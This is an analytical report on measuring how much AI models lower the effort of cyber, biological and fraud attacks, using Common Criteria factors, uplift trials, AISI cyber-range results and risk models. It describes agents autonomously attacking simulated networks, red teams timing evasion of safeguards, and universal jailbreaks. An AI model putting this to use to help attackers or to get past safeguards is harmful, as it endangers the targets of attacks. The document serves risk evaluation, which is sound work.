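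Blocked steps also make it hard to say which help mattered. In the three-step example, the model might help with only one of the first two steps:

| Steps the model helps with | Time | Expertise | Access and equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7 | 6 | 8 | 21 |
| Building only | 7 | 6 | 8 | 21 |
| Finding only | 4 | 6 | 8 | 18 |
| Both | 2 | 3 | 8 | 13 |

If a model helps only with building the attack, the rating doesn't fall, because finding the weakness still takes an expert almost a month. Help with only the finding step lowers the rating by 3 points. Help with both steps lowers it by 8, because only then can the attacker do without an expert. If one model solves the building step and its successor also solves the finding step, the entire 8-point reduction appears to come from the successor.

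*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides such credit using Shapley values, which average each contribution over every order in which the contributions could be added. The paper applies them to probabilities of success at different stages of an attack. In the example above, finding saves 3 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its share is (3 + 8) / 2 = 5.5. Building saves 0 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its share is 2.5. The shares add up to 8, but they still depend on the points scale. For a decision about the successor model, the full 8 points matter more than the successor's share, because they describe what its release would change.

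### When the model removes the last obstacle

A small reduction in the score can matter a great deal if the attacker was missing only one thing. Suppose an attack needs an expert but can be done within a day with public information, standard equipment and unlimited access. It scores 6. If the model lets a proficient person do it, the score falls to 3. The attack stays in the Basic band and at high feasibility, but proficient people who couldn't carry it out before now can.

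The ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues use, by contrast, becomes infinite if a person has no chance of success without the model, because it divides by zero. They treat an infinite ratio as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. The flag is useful, but it depends on the unaided chance being exactly zero. If the model raises the chance from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the ratio is 10, but if it raises the chance from zero to even a very small number, the result is flagged. The levels of the five factors help explain a flag, because they show which requirement disappeared and which ones remain.

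O'Donoghue's example of an attack on a phone's protected processor area suggests that the last obstacle in software may be finding a flaw that gives the attacker a reliable capability from which to build the rest of the attack. Most flaws only let an attacker crash the system. Once the attacker has one of the few useful flaws, the remaining steps are generally clear, so a model that finds just one could be enough. A model that finds a hundred more ways to crash the system saves a lot of searching, but the attacker may still be unable to complete the attack.

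The number of vulnerabilities a model finds is weak evidence of uplift. According to CERT-EU, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview autonomously found thousands of vulnerabilities. This is strong evidence that the model can do much of the searching. To rate a particular attack, an analyst would still need to know whether any of the flaws provides the capability the attacker lacks, and what the attacker has to do afterwards.

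### Tasks outside computing

The procedure would be most interesting for biological and chemical weapons or large-scale fraud, but the factors fit these tasks poorly. Common Criteria grades knowledge of the target by how closely a developer guards a product's design. Biological and chemical tasks have no developer, and fraud has a victim instead of one. The window of opportunity depends on days of access and number of samples, which matter little when the hard part is obtaining a controlled material or keeping a bank from noticing a transfer.

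An analyst would have to write new definitions. The following ones are a suggestion:

| Factor | Biological or chemical task | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | All the work, including deliveries and failed attempts | Preparing the deception, then the time for each victim |
| Specialist expertise | Scientific understanding, with hands-on skill rated separately | Understanding of the business or payment system concerned |
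| Knowledge of the target | Unpublished or controlled information about the method | Private information about the victim and their procedures |
| Window of opportunity | Getting materials and a place to work without attracting attention | Reaching the victim and finishing before anyone intervenes |
| Equipment | Laboratory equipment | Accounts, documents and communication tools |

Hands-on skill needs special care because no row covers it. Common Criteria describes expertise and knowledge of the target as the information a person needs for an attack, and defines proficient people and experts by what they are familiar with. Someone who can recite every step of a laboratory procedure may still fail at it for lack of practice. Because a language model supplies information, these definitions can easily make a layman who uses one look like an expert, even if the layman lacks the practice to carry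 out the attack.

The treatment of this skill can decide the result. Suppose a task needs an expert's understanding and an expert's hands, and a model lets a layman handle the theory:

| How the analyst rates skill | Without the model | With the model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding only | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| One rating, the higher of understanding and hands-on skill | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Two separate ratings | 6 + 6 = 12 | 0 + 6 = 6 | 6 |

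The first method leaves out the obstacle, and the second leaves out the help. Two separate ratings include both, but their sum exceeds the 8 points that the Common Criteria table allows for expertise, so the usual bands no longer apply.

The effort needed to repeat an attack also differs. Once somebody has written an attack program, copying it takes almost no effort, whereas each new attempt at a laboratory task requires materials and skilled work again, much as each smartcard attacker has to open another chip. In fraud, the time spent on each victim may matter most. If a model cuts that time from two hours to five minutes, both times score 0 points in the general Common Criteria table, but the work for a thousand victims falls from 2,000 hours to about 83.

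Even with new definitions, the points would have no basis. None of the works discussed here tests whether two months of laboratory work is about as hard to manage as getting confidential information, as giving each 7 points would imply. ENISA has separate tables for smartcards and for devices with security boxes, with different points and thresholds, although both are electronic hardware. Specialists in biology, chemistry or fraud would likewise have to set points and thresholds for their own fields, starting with past cases whose difficulty they can compare. Until then, an analyst can report which levels change for each step and which requirements still block the task, but should leave out the total and the band.

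## What experiments can supply for each factor

An analyst who lowers a task's expertise rating from expert to proficient because of an AI model needs evidence for the change. Some evidence comes from trials in which researchers give a model to some people and not to others, and some comes from tests in which a model attempts the task alone. Neither produces a level on the rating scale, so the analyst has to translate the results into one.

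### A trial's average and a rating's minimum

A trial measures how often or how fast a particular group succeeds, whereas a rating gives the least effort needed to succeed. Suppose 2 of 50 laymen succeed at an attack within a week, and 10 of another 50 succeed when they also have a model. The model has made success five times as common, but the rating may not change, because two laymen had already managed the attack in a week. If instead nobody succeeded without the model and one person succeeded with it, the expertise rating might fall from proficient to layman, even though the difference could easily be due to chance.

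Neither Common Criteria nor ISO/SAE 21434 specifies what share of laymen must succeed before an attack counts as within a layman's reach. Researchers could adopt a new convention and set the share in advance, such as half the group. Without one, a single lucky participant could change the score.

Time limits also make failures hard to rate. If participants have eight hours, those who finish show that eight hours can be enough. Those who fail might have needed ten hours or might never have succeeded, and these two cases would get very different ratings.

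### Assisted people and independent agents

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned RAND to study how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on 157 people who attempted three attack chains between September 2025 and January 2026. The tasks included network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half of the participants had AI tools, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

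Nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Differences in completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant, so chance could explain them. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either.

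Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues attribute to some combination of basic skills and motivation. Only the skills would count in an attack potential rating, because motivation earns no points. Refusals slowed participants down. Half of those with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups. An attacker using a model without safeguards would avoid this delay, so the trial may understate how much such a model helps.

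RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models write and run code themselves. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge in the prompts and intervened only a little, to get around hung processes. In the earlier trial, people with chatbots had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges.

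The agents ran on newer models (Sonnet and Opus 4.6), so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better models from that of letting them act on their own. But it shows why a trial of assisted people can miss a large change. A person using a chatbot has to know what to ask, understand the answer and carry it out. An agent does most of this itself, so the person's lack of skill matters much less.

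A rating is based on the easiest route, so the score with a model should be the lowest of the scores for a person alone, a person with AI help, and an agent that a person only starts. A trial without the agent can therefore overstate the effort an attack takes. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, AI alone, and people with AI on the same tasks.

For tasks like RAND's, the agent results support lowering the required expertise to layman. That removes 3 points if the task otherwise needs a proficient attacker and 6 if it needs an expert. The time score probably stays the same, because a skilled attacker who needs eight hours and an agent that needs one both get 0 points.

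However, researchers ran these agents, and other evidence suggests that real novices may do worse. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams gained substantially, but less skilled teams had weaker results. The unequal numbers suggest that teams chose whether to use AI, so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

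*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Less experienced participants tended to repeat prompts, hoping for a usable answer. Others with little or no experience of such competitions used AI to learn concepts they lacked and solved challenges they couldn't otherwise have approached. A layman rating is therefore safest when researchers have shown that a plain request is enough.

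Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use another model's progress on the same target, which saved time and money. Real attackers may also find partly compromised systems. But a tester who wants to rate the whole attack has to restore the target between runs, or the later run won't include all of the effort.

### Hands-on skill in the laboratory

Novices must do physical lab work such as pipetting themselves, even when an agent can type commands for them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested how much language models help with physical work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

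Together, the five tasks modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure of success was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus commonly used in gene therapy. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 includes a modest disadvantage, no effect and a more than twofold improvement.

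Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests for such cases. Researchers choose the smallest effect that would worry them and check whether the data rule it out. The estimate for a typical task is well below a fivefold increase, the threshold Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example, but the trial can't rule out a doubling.

The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants but reached it among those who attended regularly. The AI group finished this task about six days earlier on average. Across the tasks, the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

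These results don't justify a lower expertise level. If a task is within a novice's reach when at least half of novices succeed, growing cells was within reach without AI, and the whole sequence was out of reach even with it. With a 60% threshold, growing cells would be within reach only with AI. The result depends on the threshold, which is a reason to publish the success rates beside any level.

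The models sometimes failed at the parts that required only information, and often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, errors that novices may not have known enough to recognise. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show how to perform the physical steps. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) also identifies the interaction between AI, people and equipment as a likely point of failure.

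Novices gain much more on tasks they can do at a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies, including one of 57 novices whose accuracy on computer-based biology tasks was 4.16 times as high with AI. That study used models from about the same period as those Hong and colleagues used. Accuracy and task completion aren't directly comparable, but the contrast supports rating scientific understanding and hands-on skill separately.

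The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* makes the stronger claim that AI is helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not previously have done. This can be true of individual procedures even if most novices still fail to complete a long sequence of them. An analyst could use such a result to lower the rating for the procedure it covers, but not for the steps around it.

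Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available to participants only six weeks into the study. Later models may help more, so an analyst shouldn't use the result as an upper limit for current models.

### Task horizons and attackers' time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's abilities as a time horizon. It collects tasks, estimates how long each takes a skilled person, and has the model attempt them. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% horizon is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model is expected to have a 50% chance of completing it.

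A three-hour horizon therefore means that tasks taking people about three hours are at the edge of what the model can do. It doesn't mean that the model works for three hours or finishes an attack in that time. When the horizon doubles, the model can complete longer tasks than before, but it doesn't necessarily complete the old ones faster.

AISI applies the same method to cybersecurity, with a stricter success rate of 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By February 2026, AISI estimated that the leading models' horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two later models exceeded that trend. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, ran a similar study with ten security professionals. It found a 50% horizon of about three hours for two leading models, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive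 cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

Progress on tasks of this length barely changes attack potential ratings. The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, which scores 0 points for time in the general Common Criteria table, or 1 if the expert spreads the work over two days. Even if a model solved every task in a minute, the time score would fall by at most 1 point.

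If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success and takes *t* hours, an attacker who keeps trying needs *t* / *p* hours on average. At a 50% success rate, that is twice the length of one attempt. But a success rate averaged across tasks may combine tasks that a model always solves with tasks that it never solves, and then repeated attempts don't help.

AISI's results for GPT-5.5 depended on the limit on tokens, the units of text that a model processes. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the model solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Once AISI removed the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. An attacker facing a task like the sixth needs a larger token budget, which the horizon doesn't reflect.

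The horizon values are uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% after switching to a new set of tasks and new testing software. ErnestScribbler's blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that plausible errors in the human task times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, so the trend is better established than any single horizon value.

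Equal ratios don't represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Human timings are still useful for the rating without a model because they measure how long an expert needs for a step. If an estimate of 12 days is off by up to a factor of 2.3, the actual time could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 days, which corresponds to a rating of 1 to 4 points. For the rating with a model, the analyst needs the total time until the attack succeeds.

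Many real tasks also lack a clear test of success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real research work than benchmarks suggest. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

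METR's update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Neither source is about attacks, but attacks also involve both work that a program can check, such as finding a password that works, and work that requires judgement, such as deciding which of several leads to pursue. A lower time score is easier to defend for work that a program can check.

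### Attacks on simulated networks

Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, provide better evidence for a rating because the model must complete a multi-step attack. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a 32-step attack on a company and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance improved as models used more computing power, with no sign of levelling off. A failure with little computing power therefore doesn't show that the attack is beyond the model.

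In AISI's tests in spring 2026, a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. Both networks were undefended. The model also started with initial access, so an analyst can't use these results to lower the estimated effort of getting into a network.

The newest range, Zero Energy, is harder. AISI built it with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, two OpenAI models took control of the protected part of the network without human help. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median times and costs, to which the table adds the Common Criteria points for time:

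| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost | Points for time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved every run | 15.4 hours | $168 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved it | – | – | – |

These times cover a complete attack, so an analyst can use them directly when rating an attacker who has a model. The newer Astra model cut the median time by almost two thirds, which is worth 1 point. The change from failure to success matters much more, but the points for time can't reflect it.

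According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. That result is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, and all the attempts were on one network. To calculate how much time the model saves, AISI would also need times for skilled people attacking the same network.

AISI underestimated models when it predicted that none released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. In biology, forecasters overestimated the benefit of AI. Experts and experienced forecasters expected 27% of Hong and colleagues' participants to complete the core tasks with AI and 12% without it, but only 5.2% did so with AI and 6.6% without it. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they show that an analyst shouldn't rely on expert opinion alone when filling in the with-model column.

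### Knowledge of the target

None of these experiments shows a model obtaining information that a developer keeps secret. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants had to find suitable methods and choose the correct materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Participants with AI submitted their first requests sooner, but they chose the correct materials at about the same rate as those without it. Common Criteria already scores public information 0 for knowledge, so time saved searching for it counts under elapsed time.

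On Zero Energy, the models started with network access but no login details for the target systems. They formed hypotheses, tested them, and combined what they learned from different systems. This shows that a model can work out a good deal about an unfamiliar network. As with reverse engineering, that work counts toward the time factor.

A direct experiment would give all participants the same public documents and withhold one design detail that the attack requires. Half the participants would also get a model. If the participants with the model worked out the detail, the researchers could record how long it took. If they failed, the analyst would have to keep the points for knowledge of the target.

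### Access and equipment

The evidence is weakest for window of opportunity. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no security team was watching or responding. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warns that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. A network configuration error also gave the models better access than AISI intended, because they could reach internal services without first breaking into the outer computers.

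The test had no defenders, and their absence could matter more than anything it measured. For example, suppose a layman starts the attack, the information is public, access is unlimited, and an unguarded model counts as bespoke equipment because its distribution is restricted. With GPT-6.2 Astra's median time, the attack scores 7 points, all for equipment. If a security team made access difficult, the score would rise to 17. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding defenders who can detect and counter an attack, and AISI is developing tests with active defences.

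Faster work can reduce how long an attacker needs access to the target, but the analyst shouldn't lower the access score automatically. A model that tries many approaches quickly might attract more attention than a patient human attacker. If the defenders disconnect it after a failed attempt, the attacker can't keep retrying until the attack works.

The evidence on equipment is better for software than for physical tools. According to Sperisen and colleagues, unskilled attackers used to depend on programs that skilled programmers had prepared, but Claude Code now writes and runs such programs on request. On Zero Energy, the models built or repaired their own tools. If a publicly available model can write an attack program, this evidence supports rating the program as standard rather than specialised equipment, a reduction of 4 points.

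The model itself still counts as equipment. RAND used publicly available models, but AISI disabled the safeguards on the Astra models, so AISI's results don't show what the public versions would do. Restricting access to a model may also protect for only a limited time. In July 2026, AISI found that the best downloadable models were catching up with the leading closed models on cyber tasks. Downloadable models released between January and September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind.

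There is little basis for changing the equipment score for biological tasks. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and excluded the work of acquiring materials and setting up the lab, so the trial can't show whether AI would help someone obtain the equipment, even if it helps them use it.

### Proxy tasks and missing numbers

Researchers can't ask participants to build a weapon or attack a real company, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer but require similar abilities. Results from a proxy justify changing a score only if success on it predicts success on the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose describing both tasks by 18 characteristics, such as complexity, expertise, tools, materials and detectability, and calculating how similar they are. They would then test whether greater similarity means that uplift on one task predicts uplift on the other.

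In their worked example, a similarity of 0.78 gives an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. But they assumed the values in the formula for illustration, and the same values would give a proxy with zero similarity a 68% chance. The example also requires a correlation of only 0.25 for validity, at which the proxy explains about 6% of the variation in the dangerous task. The method needs data from many pairs of tasks before anyone can use its percentages.

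The five factors give an analyst a simpler way to compare the proxy with the real task. The experiment provides no evidence about equipment if the proxy comes with a laboratory and the real task doesn't, or about detection if nobody monitors the simulated network. It may still provide good evidence about expertise and time, so the analyst doesn't have to accept or reject the whole experiment.

Many published studies don't report enough for even this comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed nine public evaluations of harmful tasks. Four didn't report a sample size, four didn't report the figures needed to calculate uplift, and only one made its data available. The two evaluations with statistically significant results both had people draft plans for acquiring bioweapons, which tests their understanding but not their ability to carry out the plans.

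Results for the same model can also vary. On the planning task, Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an uplift ratio of 2.1, while a later report gave 1.5 for that model and found no significant effect. Without the sample sizes, readers can't judge how much of this difference is due to chance.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners about the problems of running such trials. They document solutions including shared libraries of standard tasks and test systems with recorded versions, which would make it easier to compare models over time. Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest predicting the uplift of new models from benchmark scores and reserving human trials for spot checks. Hong and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on these predictions for laboratory work, because models that did well on biology benchmarks gave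 novices only modest help.

For use in a rating, a study should report each participant's skill level, the time until success, and the information, access and equipment that the researchers supplied. The following changes are the ones that the current evidence can support:

| Factor | Best evidence | Defensible change |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Complete attacks on Zero Energy in a median of 15.4 or 42.6 hours (AISI, Help Net Security) | Use measured times for similar digital attacks and add failed attempts. Don't convert a task horizon into points. |
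| Expertise, digital tasks | Agents solved RAND's challenges with simple prompts (Sperisen and colleagues) | Lower to layman for similar undefended targets. Otherwise give a range. |
| Expertise, laboratory tasks | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI and 6.6% without it (Hong and colleagues) | No change in level, but a modest benefit remains possible. |
| Knowledge of the target | Models worked out parts of an unfamiliar network (Help Net Security) | No change for guarded information. Count analysis of the target as time. |
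| Window of opportunity | No test against a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine) | No change. |
| Equipment, software | Agents wrote and ran attack programs (Sperisen and colleagues) | Lower from specialised to standard if a public model can write the program. |
| Equipment, physical | The researchers supplied the laboratory (Hong and colleagues) | No change. |

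## From lower effort to higher risk

If an AI model lets a layman carry out an expert's attack, the attack's rating falls by 6 points in the Common Criteria table. The resulting harm depends on how many laymen would try, how often, against how many targets, and how much damage each success would do. The five factors cover none of these quantities. The risk matrix in ISO/SAE 21434 adds the damage but not the number of attackers, attempts or targets.

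### Many attempts at the same attack

If attempts at an attack are independent and each has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Attempts | 1 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one success | 5% | 40% | 64% | 99% |
| Expected number of successes | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |

The effort rating is the same in every column because each attempt takes the same time, skill and equipment. With ten attempts, a model that doubled the success rate from 5% to 10% would raise the chance of at least one success to 65%. Doubling the number of attempts at the 5% rate would raise it to 64%. An evaluator might notice the higher success rate, since it shortens the expected time to a success. If the extra attempts come from more people trying, the rating does not reflect them.

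The calculation depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If all 100 attackers use the same exploit, and the 5% is an analyst's estimate of the chance that the exploit works at all, 100 attempts have the same 5% chance of producing a success as one attempt. Defenders who learn from early attempts also make later ones less likely to succeed.

Attacks that take less effort don't automatically become more common either. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that attackers adopt an AI tool if it cuts their costs, lets them reach more victims, requires little skill or helps them evade defences. Using AI for phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money, seems to meet all four conditions. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release.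 The Anti-Phishing Working Group counted a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web domains.

The drop suggests that writing the emails did not limit the number of attacks. An analyst who rated only that step would have found a real reduction in effort that had little effect on the total. But adoption may have been slow, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge, and data from 2023 and 2024 provide little evidence about agents that can carry out whole attacks.

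### How long attackers will keep trying

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) combines the effort an attack takes with the effort people are willing to make. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. This one covers novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who use an AI assistant for an attack that takes at least two weeks.

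The model has two main inputs. A time-cost curve, *p*(*t*), gives the chance that an attempt succeeds if the novice spends time *t* on it. A willingness-to-pay distribution, *f*(*t*), describes how much time novices will spend. If novices make *a* attempts a year and each success causes damage *D*, the expected annual damage is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Uplift is *R* with the assistant minus *R* without it. (The paper's printed formula for the risk without an assistant contains the curve for an unprotected one, but its definitions call for the curve without AI.)

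Safeguards enter the model as added time. The developer pays a red team, a group of testers playing the attacker, to get harmful requests answered, and records how long they need to get past the safeguards. If a novice would make *Q* requests per day to an unprotected assistant, and evading the safeguards for *r* requests takes *E*(*r*) days, then

*p*_protected(*r* / *Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unprotected(*r* / *Q*)

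The novice then makes the same progress, but later. In the following invented example, safeguards double the time needed, so the novice achieves as much in two months with the protected assistant as in one month with the unprotected one.

| Time a novice will spend | Novices per year | Success without the assistant | Success with it, unprotected | Success with it, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
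| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 2 months | 30 | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| 4 months | 10 | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.7 |

The unprotected assistant adds 2.8 successes a year, and the protected one adds 0.5. If all 100 novices were willing to spend four months, the protected assistant would add 2 a year. The effort rating would stay the same, because it doesn't account for how long attackers are willing to spend.

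To get this extra information, the developer has to estimate how many people would try and how long they would persist. Clymer and colleagues would ask experts on the threat for these estimates. The final figure depends on the experts' estimates of how long people would persist as well as on the red team's measurements. The model also fixes the number of attempts per year, so a developer who expects an easier attack to draw more people has to raise *a* separately.

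In this model, the assistant affects risk only by changing how long it takes to succeed. A reduction in the skill or equipment needed therefore counts only if it shortens that time, whereas the five factors record it directly. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false but that developers can make all of them conservative. They call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

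The model can also show what happens when a safeguard fails. One person may discover and publish a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets the AI to answer any request. As with a published attack script, others can then use it without repeating the discoverer's effort. In one simulation, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit after such a discovery, so a developer who could respond within one month would have enough time. Clymer and colleagues warn that the argument is harder to make for attacks that need only a few requests or can cause harm quickly.

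### Estimating every part of a cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates the number of attackers separately instead of fixing the number of attempts. For each of nine scenarios, it calculates

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The scenarios range from an amateur redirecting invoice payments to a state stealing weapons designs. Some are paired by the size of the target. In one pair, ransomware criminals steal and encrypt the data of a small or large firm and demand payment. In another, attackers sabotage a small or large electricity network. The pairs are meant to test whether AI helps attackers move on to bigger targets.

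The four quantities multiply, so modest changes can have a large combined effect. If AI raised each by 50%, expected harm would be about five times as high (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1). An effort rating might reflect part of the change in success and none of the change in the other three quantities.

The chance of success is itself a product. Analysts divide the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and estimate the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, reuse the values for ransomware against small firms:

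0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.084

Each step has at least an even chance of success, but the whole attack succeeds only about 8% of the time. If a model raised the chance of completing the first step, getting into the network, from 0.60 to 0.90, the chance for the whole attack would rise by half, to about 12.5%. An effort rating that takes the highest level of each factor might not change, because the other steps would still need the same expert.

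Probabilities can also account for alternative routes. If an attacker can try three independent methods, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 49%. Under the example rule in ISO/SAE 21434, the easiest route sets the rating, so the other two don't change it.

The weakness is the source of the numbers, which are expert estimates. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered one scenario, ransomware against small firms. They estimated each quantity assuming that attackers had a model able to solve a particular benchmark task, then repeated this for progressively harder tasks. With ten quantities and five tasks, each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons. The experts then discussed their differences and estimated again.

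For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. The researchers then drew random values from the estimated ranges many times to produce a distribution of annual harm.

With the best AI models of October 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. None of the four quantities contributed most to the increase in every scenario, and attempts per attacker never contributed most. In the one scenario that both groups rated, human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk than simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The choice of estimator can therefore affect the result more than the difference between two AI models.

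Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder the attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average even where their best guess barely changed. The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

Even with better experts, the pre-AI baseline would have gaps, because attackers rarely publish how often they try or fail and many victims don't disclose attacks. The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's capabilities and that defenders don't adapt. Clymer and colleagues' time curve could address the first assumption by estimating how much safeguards slow attackers.

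### Attacker tiers and a dollar estimate

Anterola and colleagues use a similar multiplication to compare AI developers' safety thresholds. They sort attackers into five tiers, from low-skilled people who attack in large numbers (AT1) to nation-state operators (AT5). Starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, they divide this sum among ten kinds of attack and assume how many extra attempts AI would cause. For a publicly available model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, the extra harm comes to $67.9 billion a year:

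| Tier | Kinds of attack | Extra attempts per year | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | Phishing for passwords, common malware | 19 million | $26.4 billion |
| AT2 | Business email fraud, ransomware against small firms | 350,000 | $23.3 billion |
| AT3 | Ransomware and data theft at large organisations | 7,500 | $18.0 billion |
| AT4 | Attacks using unknown flaws or compromised suppliers | 160 | $0.24 billion |
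| AT5 | Disruption of critical infrastructure, national-scale compromise | 1 or 2 | $0.01 billion |

In this model, nearly three quarters of the harm comes from the two lowest tiers. Many of these attacks would probably be in the Basic band with or without AI, so an effort rating would change little or not at all where the model predicts the most harm.

The total depends strongly on assumptions that have little to do with the AI model's skill. The next table lists the paper's own figures, except for the last three rows, which are new calculations from its inputs.

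| Assumption changed | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| Cybercrime costs $100 billion a year instead of $500 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Cybercrime costs $1 trillion a year | $135.8 billion |
| Defenders' own use of AI halves the harm from AT1 and AT2 | $43.1 billion |
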